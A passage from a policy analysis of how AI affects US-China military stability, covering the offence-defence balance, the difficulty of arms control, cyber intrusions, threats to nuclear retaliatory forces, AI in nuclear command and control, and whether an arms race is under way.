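Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first, because two small random searches seldom find the same flaws. Later they help the defender, because the flaws run out. Which side gets the better tools first matters more than either effect. If the attacker's effort rises to 8 while the defender's stays at 2, the attacker holds 6.4 zero-days. If the efforts are reversed, the attacker holds 0.4.

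Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground war. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit from each army, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through. When each side has one unit, the attacker gets 0.8 of a unit through. When each has two, it gets 1.2 units through. When each has five, it gets nothing through, because the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to hold the line.

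The zero-day calculation is simpler than real cyber conflict. Programmers keep adding flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than new ones arrive and then install the repairs, which can take months on a warship or in a power station. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. Recent tests of AI models cannot settle which effect is stronger. The British test on a simulated company network, for example, had no active defenders, so it measured only the ability to attack.

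Missile defence does not seem to reverse in this way. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, and every missile that gets past them hits. Four per cent get through, which means one missile from a salvo of 25 and four from a salvo of 100, so the defender is worse off against the larger salvo even with the same ratio of interceptors to missiles. It could avoid this only by firing far more interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. AI could help by raising each interceptor's success rate. At 90 per cent, only one missile in a hundred would get through. The balance at sea depends on whether AI improves interception faster than it helps the other side build and coordinate larger salvos.

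Drone swarms might eventually favour the defender. Defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

### Does an advantage for attack always make things worse?

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are more likely but smaller and quicker, so states suffer less than when the advantage is moderate. This challenges Jervis's theory, which implies that the world becomes more dangerous as attack becomes easier. The result is not reassuring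 for two nuclear powers, since the loser of a quick conventional war might consider using nuclear weapons. But it suggests that a modest shift towards attack, which AI seems most likely to bring at first, could be worse than a large one.

Leaders may also misjudge the shift, as they did before 1914. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people overrate a new technology (a "hype period") and then trust it too little once it has improved (a "trust gap"). In a hype period, two governments could behave as if attack had a large advantage even if their AI were too unreliable to provide one. The essay also warns that there is not yet enough evidence to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically.

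### Why software hides its purpose

AI has a clearer effect on whether a rival can tell attack from defence, and it mostly makes this harder. An image-recognition model that can count lorries at a supply depot can also learn to pick out missile launchers. Software like Maven can be used for both logistics and targeting, and a rival that learned of it would not know which use mattered more.

Software updates make it even harder for a rival to tell attack from defence. A drone that now relies on a pilot to pick targets from its video might pick its own after an update. An interceptor that attacks drones above its own base might, with new code, attack aircraft parked at another country's base. Satellite images would look the same before and after. A government that removed a dangerous function would also find it harder to reassure others, because it would have no visible change to point to.

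A rival cannot count software as it counts submarines. It may be able to estimate how many drones a factory makes or how large a data centre is, but it cannot tell from either figure what the programs can do, and an army with one good program can run thousands of copies.

### The dead zone for arms control

A rival that cannot tell what a technology is for will be reluctant to sign an agreement limiting it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain when this problem prevents an agreement. They use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, whereas Jervis used it to mean how easily an observer can tell attack from defence. They combine it with integration, which is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

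Each property creates a problem for negotiators. When military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs closer inspection to catch cheating. When a technology is widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology poses only the first problem. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments let them in. Warships pose only the second problem. Navies don't want foreigners in their shipyards, but heavy guns and armour are visible from outside, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on ordinary intelligence.

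When a technology has both problems, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Five of the 24 weapon technologies in their data spent some period there: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement to emerge was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The failed Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems interact. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in 1978 Moscow repeatedly asked to add the planned American space shuttle to the list of banned weapons. Washington refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

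Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to learn what it is for, and the same code could reveal a great deal about other weapons and commercial products. This is a forecast in their conclusion, not a finding from their data, which include only technologies that can be weapons or carry them. General-purpose AI would not have qualified, because the data exclude components and supporting technologies.

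Their forecast seems right for AI as software, such as a targeting program or a general-purpose language model. It is less convincing for weapons that contain AI. Vaynman and Volpe place cruise missiles among the technologies that outsiders can recognise and that states have managed to limit, and a cruise missile with better guidance software is still recognisable. A treaty could still cap the number of missiles, although it could not easily limit their autonomy.

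### The cybersecurity dilemma

Attack and defence are hardest to tell apart in cyber operations because the tools have no outward form. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how two governments that mean each other no harm can still end up threatening each other. To damage a particular network, a state usually has to break in early, study the system and tailor its tools to it, even if it only wants the option of retaliating in a future war. A government that finds a foreign state inside its power grid cannot tell that this is all the intruder wants.

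States also break into rivals' networks to defend their own. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. The agency learned the operators' past victims, next targets and tools. That information helped the Americans protect their networks, but a Chinese official who discovered the American intrusion would have had little reason to believe it was defensive.

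Buchanan adds that the victim is right to worry whatever the intruder intends. Attackers who wiped computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than an intruder with purely defensive aims would have. The victim therefore has to judge the danger by how much it trusts the other government, how important the network is and how much it fears cyber attack in general. Between Washington and Beijing, all three are likely to lead the victim to assume the worse intent.

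Espionage can cause damage by accident. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan described Syria's loss of internet access in 2012. Snowden attributed the outage to a mistake during an espionage operation.

AI could worsen the security dilemma by allowing states to break into many more networks, as the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 suggests. It could also change how early they need to break in. Buchanan's argument starts from the fact that a targeted attack takes a long time to prepare, which is why states break in years ahead. If AI agents could find a way in and build a tailored attack within days, a government would have less need to keep intruders inside a rival's networks in peacetime. The rival would then find fewer alarming intrusions but have less warning of a real attack.

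### What a rival can still see

AI does not remove physical limits such as fuel, and rivals can still distinguish some offensive forces from defensive ones by observing where they are based, how far they reach, what they carry and what they practise. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres, launched from a beach in Taiwan, can hit landing craft but cannot reach the mainland. A unit that trains only to shoot down drones looks different from one that rehearses strikes on airfields. A warhead built to break open hardened shelters suggests an offensive purpose, since it has little use against landing craft.

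States can also make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington demanded inspections of both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the talks succeeded because missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart, while other scholars credit better satellites.

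These clues have limits. Ukrainian drones were carried into Russia on lorries, which shows that short-range weapons can still be used to attack if someone can bring them close in secret, and small weapons are easy to hide. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes a more basic objection from offensive realists, who expect states to seek power when they can. They think rivals cannot learn much from military posture because an aggressor has a strong incentive to disguise its plans. That seems too strong, because an aggressor that bought only short-range weapons to look harmless would give up much of its ability to attack.

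Even clear evidence of what a weapon can do may not reassure a rival in the case of Taiwan, because the United States and China could agree on the evidence and still disagree about who is threatening whom. Americans would describe short-range drones on the island as plainly defensive, but Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and may see the same drones as an obstacle to unification.

### Which of Jervis's four worlds fits?

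Which of Jervis's four worlds applies depends on the type of AI system. The table gives a judgement for each type, based on present evidence.

| Type of system | Who has the advantage? | Can a rival tell attack from defence? | Closest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones and sensors against an invasion | Defender, judging by Ukraine | Often, from range and basing | Close to doubly stable |
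| Long-range missiles and drones with AI guidance | Attacker, unless interception improves faster than salvos grow | Rarely: the same missile can sink an invasion fleet or strike a port | Doubly dangerous |
| Air defences against conventional attack | Defender against small salvos, attacker against large ones | Partly: mobile defences can also cover an advance | A mild dilemma that large salvos could make severe |
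| Targeting and decision-support software | Probably whoever strikes first | No | Doubly dangerous |
| Cyber tools | Probably the attacker for now; perhaps the defender later | No | Doubly dangerous, but could become milder |

The entry for cyber tools is the most likely to change, because defenders who find and repair flaws fast enough could shift the advantage to defence, though this would not make anyone's intentions clearer. Jervis thought careful governments could manage such a world.

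No type of system fits Jervis's remaining world, in which attack has the advantage but rivals can recognise offensive weapons and so get warning of aggression. Long-range missiles come closest, since satellites can often spot their launchers and factories. But the United States wants them to defend Taiwan from a distance and China wants them to keep American forces away, so each can call its own purchases defensive.

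An army could use targeting software to connect short-range drones and coastal sensors to a network that finds targets for missiles hundreds of kilometres away. A rival that saw only the drones and sensors would miss the long-range targeting, which threatened it most.

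## Could AI put a nuclear retaliatory force at risk?

Software that finds missile launchers for an air campaign could also help find nuclear ones, and a country that lost its second-strike capability could no longer deter a nuclear attack. This worry is older than AI. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* mentions a secret American study from 1983 that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also good at tracking Soviet missile submarines at the time. Even so, no president came close to ordering such a strike.

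Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article about what AI might change. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the command network so that the order to retaliate never arrives, or build missile defences that stop whatever its rival launches. It would probably combine the three, since destroying more missiles first would leave fewer for its defences to stop.

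### Finding launchers and submarines

China keeps nuclear missiles in silos, on large trucks and in submarines. Silos don't move, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. The trucks are easy to destroy but hard to find once they have left their bases. Pimpale points out that China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would already know where most of them were. Tracking matters if the target country has had some warning and sent its launchers out.

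To find dispersed launchers, an attacker has to combine satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other intelligence, much as Maven does for conventional targets. AI is well suited to this task, and there are plenty of photographs from China's parades that a model could use to learn what the launchers look like. Finding launchers faster would reduce the area an attacker has to hit. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and that area grows quickly with delay. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, which is nine times the area, though roads and terrain limit where the truck can go.

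Recognising a launcher is therefore only part of the job. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that the attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. The other side can make each of these steps harder cheaply, and without AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive its launchers faster or move them in short bursts. In a crisis it could also attack the attacker's satellites.

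Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, and low-frequency sound, which travels far, gets distorted and lost in background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might help by combining weak signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and radar satellites that can, in some conditions, detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale says satellites that scan the sea with lasers could also detect submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather.

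A satellite would see a submarine only briefly, and a day later the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, even at 5 knots. The attacker would need underwater drones to follow it, and Horowitz doubts that drones can do this. They would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they are small, short of power and hard to communicate with under water. Watching even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines must use to reach the open ocean would take better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better software.

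Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. China's submarines also mostly stay close to home, where it can protect them with its own sensors, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked in the open Atlantic. The main doubt is how quickly AI could improve undersea sensing. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) relays a scenario in which AI makes progress ten times faster. Technology that experts would have expected at the end of the century would arrive by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. There is no public evidence that any country can now track all of a rival's submarines or mobile launchers.

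### How many launchers would survive?

An attacker needs near-perfect results because one surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose a country has *n* launchers and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. The average number of survivors is *n* × (1 − *p*). If the outcomes are independent, meaning that destroying one launcher doesn't change the odds of destroying the others, the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*.

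| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |

A modest improvement in tracking could alarm a government because, as the first two rows show, raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent makes a perfect strike about 60 times as likely. The last row shows why governments respond by building more launchers. To get back to a 37 per cent chance of a perfect strike against 300 launchers, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one.

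Such figures are very hard to reach, because each kill depends on several steps. If the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of completing each of four steps (finding a launcher, keeping track of it, getting its position to a weapon and hitting it), the overall chance is only about 92 per cent, and about eight launchers in a hundred would survive. Better image recognition would improve only the first step.

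Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, published a more detailed model in *Living with Uncertainty* (*International Security*, 2020). He simulated Soviet and American first strikes on China and concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He argues that China has relied on its rivals' uncertainty, since no attacker could be sure of destroying every missile. This resembles the second row of the table, where the attacker expects one missile to survive and faces a nearly two-in-three chance of retaliation.

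The comparison suggests that China is more exposed to AI than a country with many more survivable weapons than it needs to retaliate. If China's deterrent rests on an attacker's doubts, anything that reduces those doubts threatens it, including software that only makes American officers more confident. But Wu published his model before outsiders found the hundreds of silos that China was building in its northern deserts, so the results describe a smaller force than the one China has now.

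### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Real launchers don't fail independently, because they share command networks, software and warning systems. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and a 30 per cent chance of disabling the network that carries the order to fire. This second risk raises the chance that no missile is fired from 0.6 per cent to about 30 per cent, because surviving crews would not receive the order if the network failed. Building 200 more launchers would barely change that, so the defending country would do better to build a second network.

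Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. If its image-recognition model was not trained on images of a certain type of netting, it may miss every launcher that uses it. If a single fault decided the whole operation, a 95 per cent chance against each launcher would mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none and facing the whole arsenal. The average number of survivors would still be five, as it was with independent outcomes, but complete success and complete failure would both be far more likely.

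AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts and the satellites that watch for missile launches. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, which lie about 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying them. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible route and the hardest for outsiders to assess. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, and such a large mix of old and new software probably has flaws that a capable AI could find.

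Using those flaws in a first strike would be difficult. Nuclear command networks are probably a state's best-protected networks. An attacker would need to stay inside for a long time, and being discovered could start the crisis the attacker was preparing for. The attacker also couldn't test its tools on the real network, since a test might look like the start of an attack. Even a successful intrusion would probably disrupt the network only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered.

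Some countries have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may include an order to retaliate. The commander opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about whether Moscow ever deployed it fully. Arrangements like these make a strike on the command network less useful, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch easier.

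### Stopping the missiles that survive

American missile defences are currently far too small to protect the country from a Chinese attack. Pimpale counts 44 US interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads, and any others would go unopposed. It would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each of the 11 and about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

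Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, work out where each missile is going and hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could speed up the calculations and help to tell real warheads from decoys. But a model learns to do this from data about decoys, and a rival that knows its tests are being watched can hide its decoys or change how they behave to mislead the model. Winter-Levy said that Washington was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

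Pimpale thinks interceptors in orbit could change this by reaching a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small share would be near any given launch site at one time, and he estimates a working system would need about 100,000. The United States is already pursuing the idea through its Golden Dome programme.

### Could a lead in AI overturn deterrence?

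Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes the fullest recent case that AI could put a nuclear retaliatory force at risk. Most of the debate, in *Foreign Affairs* and elsewhere, is about whether AI can find nuclear forces. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) focuses mainly on cost. He thinks expense and scale have always been the obstacles to a disarming strike, and that an AI lead could remove them by the mid-2030s.

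His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can offset each new interceptor for a tenth of its price. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. The leader could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it needed, and its rival would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a large enough advantage.

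He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would remove some of the moral reluctance that has helped prevent nuclear war.

The size of the saving is the weak point in Pimpale's argument. He supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and the cost of producing what they sold 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. To get the tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale has some reasons to expect large savings in production too, since parts such as the cameras that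 satellites use to find their orientation cost far more than their materials, and defence contractors carry extra costs for security and regulation. But he accepts that the need for experiments with real hardware would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development.

Decoys could also defeat the cheaper interceptors. If each missile released ten decoys that the defence could not recognise, the defender would need eleven interceptors for each missile. Even at $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $1.1 million, more than the missile.

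A country that expected this could expand its arsenal, try to slow its rival's AI by sabotage or worse, or seek a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors. Pimpale doubts that a treaty would work, because the leading country would have little reason to give up an advantage only it had.

### Why sceptics expect retaliation to survive

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would be too uncertain to attempt, even with AI far more capable than today's. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against real submarines and launchers. Without realistic tests, an AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. Fearon also cites Edward Geist,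 who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer, because the information is incomplete and the target country can multiply decoys.

Randomness also limits prediction. If a commander chooses a launcher's route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the route beforehand. A country worried about its submarines could put some of them in large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where foreign navies cannot follow. If a rival's missile defences improved greatly, a country could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the rival's cities. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences.

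Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar view with less certainty. Lalwani asks whether a president would stake American cities on an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Jim Mitre and his fellow editors introduce Fearon's chapter as "strategic sobriety", but they treat the effect of AI on nuclear stability as an open question because leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about that effect.

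Much of the disagreement is about time. Pimpale assumes that the leading country's AI will let it adapt faster than its rival, while the sceptics assume that the rival will have time to respond and that its cheap responses will work. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden jump in AI capabilities could change the answer. On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger argument about a deliberate first strike. Putting nets over a road costs far less than a satellite constellation, and the attacker has to succeed against every countermeasure at once. But their argument depends on threatened countries responding, and those responses carry dangers of their own.

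### Why a force need only look vulnerable

A government has to plan against what its rival might be able to do, because proof that its retaliatory force is vulnerable would come from a successful attack. According to a RAND workshop report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), a tracking and targeting system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works.

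A nearly effective system could be more dangerous than a fully effective one because the threatened country would still have weapons and a reason to use them. If it expected to lose its deterrent next year, or in the next hour of a crisis, it might use its weapons while it still could. Fearon thinks a calculated surprise attack is unlikely and sees more risk in mutual fear of this kind during a crisis or the early days of a war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

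Conventional targeting could also make China fear for its nuclear force. The United States has good reasons to track Chinese missile trucks that threaten its ships and bases, and the software that finds them could also find nuclear ones. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Chinese officers watching American drones and satellites search for anti-ship missiles might think the United States was preparing a disarming strike.

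### China's build-up and its many causes

China's nuclear growth is the most important evidence on whether this fear already affects policy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. In its annual report on China, published in December 2025, the Pentagon put the Chinese total in the low 600s at the end of 2024, which suggests slower growth, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI counted about 350 new missile silos that were finished or nearly finished, and the Pentagon thought China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them.

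New silos help protect a retaliatory force even if some are empty. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of 350 silos would need 700, close to half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty with Russia allowed the United States to deploy.

The Pentagon also reports that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese satellites can apparently detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. Russia has said it is helping China build a warning system. China could launch on warning without breaking its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since its enemy would already have fired. But its leaders would have to decide quickly whether the warning was real. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour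 to arrive. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, while a missile fired from a submarine near China's coast could arrive in ten.

This posture fits a country that has lost confidence in hiding its missiles. Silos are easy to find, so a government that builds hundreds of them is relying on numbers and quick launch. But that does not mean AI caused the change. Researchers found the new silo fields in commercial satellite pictures in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and well before the Pentagon began using large language models for targeting. Chinese analysts had complained for years about American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, which threaten China's deterrent with or without AI. Beijing may also want a larger force to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, or because it thinks a great power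 should have one. Some of the new missiles replace old liquid-fuelled ones that took a long time to prepare. AI is best seen as a new reason to continue the buildup, and that reason could become more important as tracking improves.

There is little doubt that China's nuclear arsenal is growing, because its silos are visible in satellite images. The number of warheads is less certain, since neither the Pentagon nor SIPRI can count them directly, and the Pentagon has an interest in portraying the Chinese threat as large.

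### AI inside nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a country uses to detect attacks and order the use of its nuclear weapons. Computers have been part of these systems since the Cold War. The United States, for example, has long been able to send a launch order automatically to dispersed commanders once a human has activated the system.

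American officials describe AI as a way to handle information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. The most likely uses are sorting data from satellites and radars, spotting launches and helping to plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that the United States needs to give governance as much attention as new equipment while it modernises its command system.

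Less is public about China. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis that found China using AI to manage warships and using large language models to evaluate patterns in threats. Neither use necessarily involves nuclear forces. But AI would be a natural addition to the warning system China is building, because launch on warning depends on interpreting sensor data within minutes. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in everything that informs that decision.

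AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch, partly because AI is easy to deceive and has little relevant data to learn from. The more realistic danger is that AI gives bad advice to people who trust it. Nobody has records of real nuclear attacks, so an early-warning model would have to learn from simulations, and an enemy or a third party might find a way to fool it.

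Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed problems it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. By contrast, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that it had malfunctioned.

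Petrov's scepticism made sense because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. An alarm then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to believe it and little time to check.

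AI could also make false alarms less dangerous. Horowitz suggests that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think, and that militaries have strong reasons to test such systems before trusting them because they want their weapons to work and stay under control. Whether leaders would use the extra time to think depends on the procedures for responding to a warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. An officer with two minutes to confirm a computer's warning would meet the requirement, as would one with twenty minutes and a separate set of sensors.

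## Does AI drive the two countries into an arms race?

An arms race is a build-up in which two rivals expand their forces quickly, each because the other is doing so. Politicians and journalists use the phrase for almost any competition over AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject it for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that a narrower race could develop over its military uses.

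Credible restraint by either China or the United States should slow both if they are mostly reacting to each other, but it will change little if each is following its own plans or wants to dominate.

### What the budgets show

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre applies a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, an arms race occurs when two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and as much as 25.

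Scharre found that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race that concern rivalry, but not the one that concerns spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

That figure is now out of date. The Pentagon's 2026 budget line for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion, which would mean growth of about 18 per cent a year since 2020. The comparison is rough because the newer figure includes whole drones as well as research. Wallace's test also applies to total military spending, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military can change its habits fast enough to use the technology.

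Total defence spending offers mixed evidence of an arms race. China's published defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year since 2023, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. In January 2026 Trump called for an American defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from about $1 trillion. If Congress agreed, the United States would easily pass the threshold, but China would not, and much of the American money would go to ships, munitions and missile defences.

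Spending may also be a poor measure of competition in software, which costs little to copy. Scharre suggests using "arms race" as biologists do, for cases in which predator and prey both become faster and neither gains an advantage. Two armies could similarly compete to make decisions faster, each handing more of them to machines because the other has. Both would end up with less control and no lasting advantage.

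Haste can also lead militaries to field unsafe systems. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can skip safety tests even when it is not racing a rival.

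### Are they reacting to each other?

Arms races do not reliably cause wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) links the danger to the rivalry, the offence-defence balance and whether the countries are responding to each other or only modernising their forces in parallel, each for its own reasons.

The United States and China appear to have made their first big commitments to AI in parallel. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017. That July, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in October Xi told the armed forces to speed up intelligentisation. Both governments were responding to the same breakthroughs in machine learning. But PLA writers had also been studying the Third Offset Strategy, an American programme announced in 2014 that aimed to counter China's and Russia's larger numbers with new technology.

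Drones are a clearer case of one country reacting to the other. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that the Beijing parade of September 2025, which included drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets, convinced Pentagon officials that the American programme was behind. Officials pressed companies to move faster, and in March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making a similar drone in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. The account relies on American officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*. The Air Force had already chosen Anduril to develop the drone in April 2024, so the parade may explain the faster pace but cannot be the reason the programme exists.

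Fear of falling behind also affects decisions about software. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, relaying a New York Times report, says that the Air Force told contractors in July 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems, then withdrew the deadline about a month later. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model to protect American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China and other countries. A former senior official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

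Doctrine does not settle whether AI is driving the United States and China into an arms race. Both militaries want to make decisions faster than the enemy, but they could have reached that idea by copying each other or by studying the same technology. The Center for a New American Security's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) says that intelligentisation is partly meant to give China an edge over the United States. The Communist Party sets the schedule, aiming to modernise the PLA by 2035 and make it a "world-class" force by mid-century.

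Each country also has motives unrelated to the other's weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that profit drives most AI innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. In the United States, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use talk of a race to push for lighter regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by regulating like Europe. In China, developers pursue different goals because of constraints on the industry and government priorities, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

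These domestic motives can still start a reciprocal race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that talk of a race can produce a security dilemma by itself. A lobbyist who exaggerates the Chinese threat to defeat a regulation could therefore help create a real threat.

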